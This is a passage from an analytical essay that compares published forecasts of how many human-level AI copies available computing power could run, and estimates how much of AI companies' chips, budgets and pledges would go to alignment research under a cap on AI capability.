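The number of copies that can run on the training cluster therefore depends on how much text the developer trained on, how long training took and how fast a person is assumed to think. A larger model takes more compute to run, but it also took more compute to train, in the same proportion.

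In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used the same relationship for a hypothetical model he called GPT-2030. He calculated that the computing power that trained GPT-3 could have produced 9 × 10¹¹ tokens, or about 3,400 years of thought at 380 words a minute. For a model trained in 2030, he projected enough computing power for 1.8 million years of thought, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. He noted that Cotra and Davidson got larger numbers, and guessed this was mainly because he had allowed for developers running out of text.

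The formula supports that guess. His 1.8 million years correspond to about 160 trillion tokens of training text, or 120 trillion words. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and should grow by half by 2030. Davidson's GPT-6 would need 10¹⁵ tokens, or 750 trillion words, about as much as the whole indexed web is projected to hold in 2030. Karnofsky's 300 million years would correspond to about 40 times today's indexed web, so his figure makes sense only for an AI trained differently from the language models of 2023.

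Steinhardt estimated that GPT-2030 could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. He expected each copy to process words five times as fast as a person, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times, so 1.8 million copies would each finish a year's work in 2.4 months. That is as much labour as 39 million people working ordinary hours would do in the same time.

Faster copies don't make the chips more productive, however. At any copy speed, the training cluster takes as long to do 1.8 million years of work as it took to train the model, so the claim holds only if the training run also lasted about 2.4 months. If the run lasted 1.2 years, the upper limit Steinhardt uses elsewhere in the same essay, the cluster could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed. If it lasted 100 days, the cluster could run 6.6 million copies at human speed.

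Steinhardt points out that a developer could run copies at 125 times human speed by paying five times as much per FLOP. By his rule for trading copies for speed, one fast copy replaces 125 ordinary ones, so 1.8 million copies would become 14,400. The essay instead describes 360,000 agents each doing a year's work in three days, which would take 25 times as many chips.

He also doubted that the copies could work alone for long. He guessed that people would have to reset or redirect each one after several days' worth of work, which would take several hours at that speed. If each copy needed a five-minute check every ten hours, 1.8 million copies would need 15,000 people checking at all times.

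### Forecasts that assume tokens stay cheap

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that developers would soon be able to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Like Davidson, he accepted that a larger model should cost more per token, in proportion to the square root of its training budget, but he argued that better algorithms would cancel the increase. GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. If the cost per token stays flat, the number of copies grows as fast as the stock of chips.

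He also counted 100 tokens a minute as one human-equivalent, which is a low bar. At that rate, 100 million people would produce about 14 trillion tokens a day, and OpenAI's inference chips were producing about 19 trillion in autumn 2025. By his measure, OpenAI had 130 million human-equivalents that year, although its models could not yet do most of what 130 million people do.

The measure fails because GPT-5 used far more tokens than the measure allows for. At 100 tokens a minute, an hour of human thought is 6,000 tokens, but GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million on programming tasks that take a person an hour. Correcting for this divides Aschenbrenner's figure by 17 to 170, leaving 0.6 to 6 million. He did expect models to improve by thinking for longer, but in his table of the gains from longer thinking, hundreds of thousands of tokens correspond to a working week, not an hour.

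Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained less about how he derived his figures. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that the computing power used to train a powerful AI, on the cluster sizes expected around 2027, could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated the figures in *The Adolescence of Technology* and added that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit how fast the copies work. Multiplying millions by 10 to 100 gives tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents.

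The speed comes from a footnote in the earlier essay, according to which AI systems can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. If a page has 500 words, they write 33 tokens a second, about four times the speed at which people think. They are 10 to 100 times faster only when compared with how long a person takes to write a page. A copy that used as many tokens as GPT-5 did on programming tasks would work at 0.1 to 1.2 times human speed. Millions of copies would then do the work of a few million people at most, counting ordinary hours.

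### Four methods and a misleading average

A group taking a course on AI safety collected the forecasts of Davidson, Aschenbrenner and Amodei and added its own calculations. This is the estimate in which the printed correction for capability per token is inverted. The group applied four methods to training runs projected for 2025 to 2035, mostly counting 10 words a second as one person. For a model trained in 2030, the highest answer is nearly 800,000 times the lowest.

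| Method | What it assumes | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | The cost of a token rises as fast as the cost of training | 7,800 |
| Brain | Each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 22 million |
| Chips | 100 million H100-equivalents run a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 20 million |
| Flat cost | A token costs the same in 2030 as in 2024 | 6.1 billion |

The fixed-ratio method assumes that every later model has the same ratio of training compute to compute per token as GPT-3. In the formula above, this means keeping the training text at GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then produce a model with about 110 quadrillion parameters, more than 600,000 times as many as GPT-3. Nobody would build such a model, and the group called this method their least appealing.

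The flat-cost method starts from an estimate that ChatGPT produced about 9 million tokens a second in 2024 and multiplies it by the growth in training runs, about 9,000-fold by 2030. It makes the same assumption about cost as Aschenbrenner, but it counts 10 words a second as one person, which is eight times as many tokens per person as he uses.

The chip method is the most concrete. An H100 running GPT-4 writes about 256 tokens a second, and the group assumed that a model 100 times larger would run 100 times slower, at 2.56 tokens a second. It took the number of chips from Epoch AI's projection that manufacturers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run in 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Varying only the number of chips across that range gives between 4 million and 77 million copies. If future chips had better memory bandwidth, the central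 estimate would rise from 20 million to 65 million copies.

The group then averaged every estimate in their tables and got 2.8 billion. Without the ten highest and ten lowest, the average was 61 million. They multiplied both averages by 24 (3 for working day and night, 4 for several developers, and 2 for moving training chips to inference) and got 67 billion and 1.5 billion.

None of these averages should be used. The flat-cost method's yearly figures make up about 98 per cent of the sum behind the 2.8 billion average, so it mostly repeats that method's results for the 2030s. It also mixes 2025 with 2035, though a cap would begin at a single date. Some methods count several times because the group tried them with four different human speeds, and others count once for each year. Dropping 20 of the estimates changes the average 46-fold, which suggests that it depends mainly on which rows someone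 chose to print. Multiplying by 4 for several developers also changes whose chips are counted. The group itself advised picking a year and looking at the figures for it, which is a better use of their work.

### How takeoff models treat AI labour

Each of these forecasts gives one number for one moment. Takeoff models, which simulate how quickly AI might go from useful to far beyond human ability, calculate AI labour for every year or month. In Davidson's 2023 model, investment and better chips increase computing power, while research makes algorithms more efficient. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a better algorithm counts as extra FLOP. The largest training run determines what fraction of tasks AI can do. Chips that are not training models run AI on those tasks, people do the rest, and the output pays for more chips and research.

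*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* accepts this compounding but gives five reasons, some technical and some geopolitical, for expecting it to start later than Davidson did. A later start would usually mean more copies, because more chips would exist when AI reached human level.

Until AI can do every task, the tasks that still need people limit total research labour. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 1 million AI copies, and that research needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research labour rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) until the number of copies becomes the limit.

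| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research labour, in researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 |
| 100% | about 1 million |

Real models let people and AI partly substitute for each other, which makes the rise smoother, but most of it still comes at the end. A cap that stopped AI at 99 per cent of research tasks would leave this company with a tenth of the labour that the number of copies suggests. A model's output therefore has to be read at the capability level the cap specifies, and "human level" is too vague for that.

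Effective compute is also easy to mistake for physical compute. In one example from his report, Davidson supposed that training human-level AI takes 10³⁶ FLOP and that each copy runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If the world had 10³⁷ FLOP available in a year and spent a tenth of it on AI doing software research, it could run about 3 trillion copies. Physically performing 10³⁷ FLOP in a year would take more than 300 trillion H100s, and manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. The example is possible only because most of the FLOP represent better algorithms.

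Davidson used the 3 trillion figure to make an argument, not a forecast. He argued that with so much computing power left over, developers would let each copy think for longer and would reach human level sooner, with a smaller training run. If training took 10³⁰ FLOP and the shares stayed the same, there would be 3 million copies.

The AI Futures Project published its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and updated its timelines in 2026. The model divides research into coding, "research taste" (judgement about which experiments are worth running) and computing power for experiments. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. People still supply much of the taste at that point, so multiplying the number of copies by their speed would overstate the research labour. For a plan such as *AI 2040*, which stops at AI that outperforms top experts, the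 later milestone for that level is the relevant one. If an update moves a milestone a year earlier, fewer chips will be available when AI reaches it. At the growth Dean projected for the leading company, 3.4 times a year, there would be fewer than a third as many.

Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, models the whole economy. Investors choose how much to spend on chips, some of the chips are used for training, which raises the share of tasks AI can do, and the rest run AI workers for those tasks. At full automation, GATE's AI labour includes accountants and software engineers as well as researchers, so estimating the number of alignment researchers requires multiplying that labour by the research automation share and the alignment share.

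A reader can estimate the number of copies from any of these models by finding the date when AI reaches the cap, then dividing the total computing power of the physical chips that exist on that date by the computing power each copy needs. Using effective compute for the total would count algorithmic progress as if it were chips. The models' output for later dates doesn't describe capped AI, because it includes gains in ability that the cap is meant to prevent.

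### The forecasts side by side

The next table converts the forecasts into H100-equivalents. It assumes each one does 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful work, or 460 tokens a second, based on the output of OpenAI's inference fleet in autumn 2025. Steinhardt, Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the flat-cost method give no chip counts that can be converted directly, so their rows (marked with an asterisk) show the chips needed to generate the tokens they describe at GPT-5's efficiency. The table takes Amodei's "millions" as 3 million for illustration. Researcher-equivalents are the number of copies multiplied by their speed, counting ordinary hours only.

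| Forecast | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Per-copy rate | Copies | Speed | Researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2036 | 132 million | 0.41 | 320 million | 1 | 320 million |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 12,600 | 0.042 | 300,000 | 1 | 300,000 |
| Davidson, GPT-6 | 126 million | 4.2 | 30 million | 1 | 30 million |
| Davidson, takeoff example | 130 trillion (effective) | 42 | 3 trillion | 1 | 3 trillion |
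| Steinhardt, 2030 | 165,000* | 0.018 | 1.8 million | 5 | 9 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 362,000* | 0.0036 | 100 million | 1 | 100 million |
| Amodei, about 2027 | 217,000* | 0.0007–0.007 | 3 million | 10–100 | 30–300 million |
| Fixed ratio, 2030 | 96 million | 12,300 | 7,800 | 1 | 7,800 |
| Flat cost, 2030 | 177 million* | 0.029 | 6.1 billion | 1 | 6.1 billion |
| Brain, 2030 | 92 million | 4.2 | 22 million | 1 | 22 million |
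| Chips, 2030 | 102 million | 5.2 | 20 million | 1 | 20 million |

Dean's setting for early 2027 gives 300,000 copies at 17 times human thinking speed, which would come to about 5 million on the same basis.

Some of the forecasts agree only by coincidence. Karnofsky's 320 million and Aschenbrenner's 100 million look close, but Karnofsky's copies run on 365 times as many chips as Aschenbrenner's and each one uses 114 times as much computing power, so the two differences nearly cancel.

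### The same forecasts with one stock and one rate

Every forecast gives the same answer when the number of chips and the computing power per copy are the same. OpenAI's 480,000 inference chips could run 2.4 million researcher-equivalents at 0.2 H100-equivalents per copy, the rate behind Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers. Changing one input at a time shows why the forecasts disagree.

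| Forecast | As published | Its own rate, common chips | Its own chips, common rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 320 million | 1.2 million | 660 million |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 300,000 | 12 million | 63,000 |
| Davidson, GPT-6 | 30 million | 120,000 | 630 million |
| Steinhardt | 9 million | 26 million | 830,000 |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million | 130 million | 1.8 million |
| Amodei | 30–300 million | 66–660 million | 1.1 million |
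| Fixed ratio | 7,800 | 40 | 480 million |
| Flat cost | 6.1 billion | 17 million | 890 million |
| Brain | 22 million | 120,000 | 460 million |
| Chips | 20 million | 92,000 | 510 million |

(Davidson's takeoff example is left out, because its computing power isn't a number of chips.)

In the last column, only the chips differ. GPT-4's training cluster gives 63,000, and the forecasts for 2030 or later that assume around 100 million chips or more give 460 to 890 million. The forecasts by Steinhardt, Aschenbrenner and Amodei give about 1 to 2 million, but their chip counts were calculated from tokens and are probably far lower than the fleets they had in mind. Most of the disagreement about chips comes from forecasters choosing different years and counting different clusters, so using the same date and the same owner for the chips would remove it.

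The middle column shows the remaining disagreement. Excluding the fixed ratio, the results on the same chips run from 92,000 to several hundred million. The per-copy rate is the FLOP needed per token multiplied by the tokens per second that count as one person. Aschenbrenner's rate is about 1,150 times lower than Davidson's for GPT-6. A factor of 6 comes from the pace, which Aschenbrenner puts at 100 tokens a minute and Davidson at 10 a second. The other factor of about 190 comes from the compute needed per token, which Davidson expected to rise a hundredfold between GPT-4 and GPT-6 and Aschenbrenner expected to stay flat.

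The evidence so far favours Aschenbrenner on compute per token. Davidson's extrapolation gives GPT-5 10¹³ FLOP per token, and Epoch AI's estimate for the actual model is 17 to 100 times lower. The lower figure also helps explain why OpenAI could already have run about 26 million copies at human thinking speed in autumn 2025, whereas Steinhardt expected a developer's training cluster to run between 1.5 and 7 million in 2030. Part of the gap is due to OpenAI's inference fleet, which was much larger than the clusters that trained models in 2023.

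The number of tokens needed to do a person's work has moved in the other direction. All the forecasts that count tokens treat one model token as equal to one human token. The estimate of 0.06 to 0.6 H100-equivalents per copy, which is based on programming tasks GPT-5 finished, doesn't depend on that assumption.

Of the forecasts in the table, only Karnofsky's has a per-copy rate inside that range. He derived it from estimates of the brain's computation, not from token counts, and its agreement with the rate for GPT-5's programming is partly luck. His 132 million H100-equivalents also look less far-fetched than they did in 2022, since Epoch AI thinks a single training run in 2030 could use about 100 million. But the evidence supports his rate only for software work that can be checked. At the 2 to 18 H100-equivalents per copy suggested earlier for conceptual research, his chips would run 7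 to 70 million copies instead of 320 million.

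## What customers, training and capability research leave for alignment

Companies decide the two remaining quantities in the formula. The research automation share, *a*, depends on how many chips a company takes from customers, training and experiments to run AI researchers. The alignment share, *s*, depends on how many of those AI researchers it assigns to alignment instead of capability research, the work of making AI systems more able. The published budgets leave little for alignment, and a cap would change what alignment competes with.

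### A projected budget for 2026

Dean estimated how the leading company would divide its chips between uses in each period up to the end of 2027. He called this split a best guess and was much less confident in it than in his figures for chip production.

| Use of computing power | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
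| Customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| *Alignment, as a share of internal work* | *5%* | *3%* | *3%* |

Synthetic data is text that existing models write to train later ones. For monitoring, Dean assumed that a model that needs a tenth as much compute checks half of what the other models read and write. This would take about a twentieth as many chips as serving customers and running AI researchers.

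Internal work (synthetic data, experiments and AI researchers) takes 30 per cent of the chips in 2026. Alignment gets 3 per cent of that, or 0.9 per cent of the whole fleet. Dean's leading company averages 4 million H100-equivalents that year, so alignment has about 36,000 in total. If alignment also gets 3 per cent of the chips that run AI researchers, it has 4,800 H100-equivalents for them, enough for 2,400 researcher-equivalents at 2 each.

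In this projection, alignment's share of internal work falls, but its compute rises from about 3,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 280,000 at the end of 2027. It rises because the fleet grows sixtyfold and internal work takes up much more of it. Dean held the AI researchers at 6 per cent of the fleet in 2027, since a company running more of them would be short of chips for their experiments.

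### What companies have reported

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the earliest detailed check. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training, and $1.8 billion on running models. The documents included projections for the last quarter, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research.

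In 2025 OpenAI's computing power went about equally to research and to inference, according to Epoch AI. The company's audited accounts, which Zitron (2026) first reported on in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, are harder to interpret because research spending includes salaries. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, gives research and development as $19.2 billion and the cost of revenue as $7.5 billion, which would suggest a split of 72 to 28. About $10.6 billion of the research spending went to Microsoft, which rents OpenAI its data centres, and comparing only that payment with the cost of revenue gives 59 to 41.

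The newest figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from it that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27 per cent of that went to serving paying customers and at most 7 per cent to serving free users, so at least 66 per cent went to training, research and Claude's work inside the company.

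| | Customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's projection, 2024 | 33% | 67% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74% |
| Dean's projection, 2025 | 30% | 70% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | up to 49% | at least 51% |
| Dean's projection, 2026 | 28% | 72% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | up to 34% | at least 66% |

(The Anthropic rows count free users as customers, and Dean's 2 per cent for monitoring is in the last column.)

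Dean's figure for 2026 is close to Anthropic's, but his figure for 2025 was far too low for OpenAI. Customers' share of computing power rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. OpenAI seems to expect its customers' share to fall back. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company forecasts spending $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training.

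The reported splits are shares of spending, while Dean's are shares of chips. Anthropic pays more per unit for capacity it buys at short notice to meet customer demand, so customers' share of the chips may be slightly smaller than their share of spending.

None of these figures separates alignment from other research. Even the share used to run AI researchers is uncertain, since estimates for Anthropic's agents ranged from about 3 per cent of its fleet to nearly a third. Dean's 4 per cent is near the bottom of that range.

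### What a cap frees

In Dean's budget for 2026, training runs and the synthetic data for them use 60 per cent of the chips, or 2.4 million H100-equivalents. A cap that ended all of this work would free more than ten times the computing power used to run AI researchers.

A ban on the largest training runs alone would free much less. Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the released models, used less than half of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other research. The same pattern appears at other companies. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $480 million, roughly a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing that year. Unless the cap also covered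 the experiments that prepare for larger models, a company could keep using most of its research chips as before.

The company would then have to decide how to use any chips the cap freed. The next table uses Dean's fleet and budget for 2026 and assumes that 3 per cent of AI researchers work on alignment, unless a row gives a different share.

| What the company does | H100-equivalents running alignment researchers | Researcher-equivalents at 2 each |
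|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original budget | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| Stops training and spreads the freed chips over the other uses in proportion | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Stops training and runs AI researchers on all the freed chips | 77,000 | 38,000 |
| Keeps the original budget but moves every AI researcher to alignment | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| Stops training, runs AI researchers on the freed chips and moves them all to alignment | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |

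Stopping training multiplies alignment labour by only 2.5 if the company divides the freed chips among its other uses in the same proportions as the rest. Moving the existing AI researchers to alignment raises it 33-fold without freeing any chips. The last two rows are upper limits, because they don't count any chips the researchers would need for experiments beyond the 6 per cent that Dean allows.

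Financial commitments make the second row more likely than the last. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the chips, and those two deals run to 2033 and 2036. It can leave its deal with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A company with these commitments that could no longer train models would keep most of its chips and need customers to pay for them. It could easily find customers for copies that could do any remote job.

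### What it costs to keep a copy from a customer

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. For a company that runs copies of a human-level model, the opportunity cost of an hour of alignment research is what a customer would have paid for that hour.

Suppose a copy costs $4 to $22 an hour to run, the two prices from Anthropic's alignment studies, and a customer would pay $50 to $150 for an hour of its work. If the company has idle chips, or can rent more at the same price, it can run the alignment researcher without turning away a customer, so the research costs $4 to $22 an hour. If every chip is busy and customers are waiting, each hour of research costs the company the $50 to $150 a customer would have paid, since it pays the running cost either way.

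| | Running cost of $4 an hour | Running cost of $22 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays $50 an hour | $12.50 given up per dollar of running cost | $2.30 |
| Customer pays $150 an hour | $37.50 | $6.80 |

Running 10,000 copies day and night for a year costs between $350 million and $1.9 billion. The lost revenue is between $4.4 billion and $13 billion, compared with Anthropic's total revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026.

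Anthropic already faces this trade-off. It reports that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. Its customers paid about $6.80 for each dollar it spent serving them, and partner fees and marketing would take about $1.30 of that. On average, then, each dollar of computing that Anthropic used for research instead of customers cost it more than $5 in sales after those expenses.

Yet Anthropic spent at least twice as much on training, research and internal use as on serving paying customers, because it expects better models to earn more later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by thezvi, describes AI that improves its own successors as the core of the company's business plan. A cap on ability would remove most of that expected return. Research that makes copies cheaper would still be profitable, and so would some alignment work, since customers don't want a worker that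 deceives them. But the company would have much less commercial reason to keep two thirds of the chips away from customers.

Competition could lower the opportunity cost. If several companies sold equally able copies, they would undercut one another until an hour of alignment research cost little more than the chips needed to run it. But this requires enough chips to meet demand. While human-level AI workers are scarce, the profit from selling them would probably raise chip rents, and an outside research group that now pays $4 an hour would have to pay more.

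### When cheaper copies bring more customers

Whether alignment gets more chips as copies become more efficient depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. They would need fewer chips for the same work, but they may also buy more work. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If the price of a copy's time falls by a factor *g*, customers buy *g*ᵉ times as many hours. Each hour needs 1/*g* as many chips, so customers use *g*ᵉ⁻¹ times as many chips as before. If *e* is above 1, customers use more chips in total even though each copy needs fewer.

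The table starts from Dean's figure of 28 per cent of chips for serving customers and supposes that each copy needs a tenth of the compute to run. It assumes that alignment keeps the same share of the chips not used to serve customers.

| Elasticity, *e* | Hours customers buy | Customers' share of chips | Left for everything else | Alignment labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 9% | 91% | 12.7 times as much |
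| 1 | 10 times as many | 28% | 72% | 10 times as much |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 89% | 11% | 1.6 times as much |

With an elasticity of 1.5, alignment gets less than a sixth of the chips it had before. It still has slightly more labour, because each chip runs ten times as many copies. At an elasticity of about 1.55, customers would use all the company's chips. In practice the company would raise its price before that happened, but it would never have a commercial reason to reserve chips for alignment.

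No one has measured the elasticity of demand for human-level workers. Demand for today's models has grown fast. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, a group of Anthropic customers that spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900. Anthropic also says it cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5. But its models also became much better over that period, and part of the growth must come from customers who could not have used the older models at any price. Under a cap, quality would stay roughly flat and only the price would fall, so the 2026 figures probably overstate how much demand would rise.

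Growth could also slow if customers run out of useful work to hand over or people to supervise it. Even then, demand would probably increase most in the first years of a cap, since firms would still be working out which jobs the copies could do.

### What companies and governments have promised

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. It pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. This is the most specific promise yet about alignment's share of computing power, but press reports indicate that OpenAI did not keep it.

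Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in May 2024 that the team had never received what OpenAI promised, citing unnamed people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and the team's budget never came close to 20 per cent. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. It had just disbanded the team after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. In 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

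Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. The 20 per cent pledge would then have been about 21,000, which was only 1.2 per cent of OpenAI's fleet by the end of 2025. The pledged amount would be larger if "secured" included chips that suppliers had not yet delivered. If the actual share was 1 to 2 per cent of the 2023 fleet, it would have been 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents.

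In August 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the commitment as at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources for safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The new version covers a much larger fleet but also a much wider range of work. A company could count monitoring and pre-release tests as safety, and in Dean's budget monitoring takes more than twice as much computing power as alignment research.

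Later commitments have mostly concerned when companies should delay or stop. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the company had hoped its original commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that this had not happened. Anthropic still promises to keep to the earlier terms if it has a substantial lead over its competitors.

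The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that the 308-word accord calls for the companies to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, described it as "no substitute for hard law".

Two months later Anthropic went further on its own. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after dozens had already moved. The new transfers are about 2 per cent of the roughly 5,300 staff Anthropic had at the end of September, though a larger share of its technical staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the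 release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei described the delays as costly, and the company had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks.

Governments have spent very little on alignment compared with what companies spend on computing. The British government's Alignment Project had over £27 million for about 60 projects in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing that year. At $22 an hour for agents, the Alignment Project's entire fund would have bought about 1.7 million agent-hours, or 800 working years.

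None of the commitments from 2025 and 2026 described here reserves a share of computing power for alignment.

### Would companies choose alignment?

Michael Dickens, in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, expects the share of AI companies' research labor that goes to alignment to stay small. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent researchers have plans that rely on human-level AI for much of the alignment work. Dickens notes that AI companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small minority of them to alignment. He argues that if it would make sense to put most human-level AI on alignment, it should also make sense to put most of the human staff on it now.

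Dickens also thinks competition would be just as strong when human-level AI arrives. He expects the second company to be a few months behind at most, so the leader would say it could not spare its AI workforce for alignment, and would keep saying so as its systems became more dangerous. One reply is that companies take more risks today because today's models can't do catastrophic damage, and that they would change course once the danger was real. Dickens says he would find this easier to believe if companies were already putting safety ahead of capabilities.

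A reader who replied to the essay questions whether the share has to rise. If a company spends 5 per cent of its resources on alignment today and continues to do so with human-level AI, the AI would speed up alignment research as well as capability research, so alignment could keep pace. The commenter thinks more resources for alignment would make success more likely, but doesn't accept that a small share must fail. Alignment might also have an end point, if researchers found a method that keeps working as systems grow more able, whereas capability research would go on producing better algorithms.

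The reply adds that alignment may need less computing power per unit of labour, because it is short of researchers more than chips and researchers can do much of it as theory, without experiments. As a rough calculation, suppose 100,000 H100-equivalents are available for research and each copy needs 2 to run. If capability research uses 50 chip-hours of experiments per hour of research, each capability researcher needs 52 H100-equivalents in total. Alignment work like that in Anthropic's August study uses 0.75 chip-hours of experiments per hour, so each alignment researcher needs 2.75. Giving alignment 5 per cent of the chips would then support about 1,800 alignment researchers, about as many as the other 95 per cent would support for capabilities.

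The 50 chip-hours are an assumption. In Dean's budget for 2026, experiments use one and a half times as many chips as AI researchers do. That is 5 H100-equivalents per researcher, and alignment would need about 35 per cent of the chips to match the number of capability researchers. By the end of 2027, the experiments use nearly six times as many chips as the AI researchers, and alignment would need about 17 per cent. Alignment's advantage would also shrink if its researchers had to test on frontier models instead of small ones.

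Dickens's argument depends on a race in which capability research takes most of the AI workforce. If a treaty capping AI at human level stopped that race, the company would have less reason to prefer capability researchers, and its customers would become alignment's main competitors for chips. The argument for a constant share would change too, because alignment would no longer have to keep up with ever more capable systems. The total number of researcher-years before the cap ends would matter instead, and a fixed 5 per cent of a growing fleet could supply a great many. The commenter thinks that a pause of even a few years at about human level, with a focus on safety, would massively improve the situation, but considers it unlikely.

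Dickens's observation about staff is still the best evidence of how companies behave when no rule constrains them, and the superalignment episode fits it. If a cap relies on voluntary effort, an estimate should therefore start from an alignment share of a few per cent, as Dean's does. A larger share is plausible if something outside the company requires it.

### Setting the share by law, treaty or public project

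A law could require every developer above a certain size to use a minimum share of its computing power for alignment. Legislators would first have to specify what the percentage applies to, because 20 per cent could mean very different amounts of computing power for Dean's leading company in 2026.

| Twenty per cent of | H100-equivalents for alignment |
|---|---|
| All the company's chips | 800,000 |
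| Chips for internal work | 240,000 |
| Chips that run AI researchers | 32,000 |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023 | 21,000 |

The rule would also need a definition of alignment research that companies couldn't interpret loosely. Training a model not to flatter its users, for example, is alignment work, but it also improves the product. If the rule counted tokens or chip-hours on a company's best model, the company couldn't meet it with its oldest chips or weakest systems. Anthropic pools its computing power across four kinds of chip and doesn't disclose how it divides the total between training, research and customers, so an auditor would need records of which jobs ran where. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would put independent evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, and they could check such records. His proposal covers risk assessments, testing,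 limits on AI that improves its successors and the pace of development, but by Mathur's account it sets no minimum for alignment.

A legal minimum would also remove each company's reason to leave alignment research to others. An alignment method that works helps every developer that learns of it, but only the company that pays for the research loses customers. Thezvi concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did the same, and a rule that applied to everyone would meet that condition.

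A treaty could set the same percentage for several countries, but checking it would be harder than checking a ban on large training runs. Such a run needs thousands of chips working together for months, whereas a copy doing alignment research uses the same model on the same chips as a copy writing software for a customer. Inspectors would have to see the work, which rival governments would be reluctant to allow. American companies also own far more chips than Chinese companies, so under equal percentages the United States would supply most of the labour. If both sides shared the results, the United States might ask for something in return.

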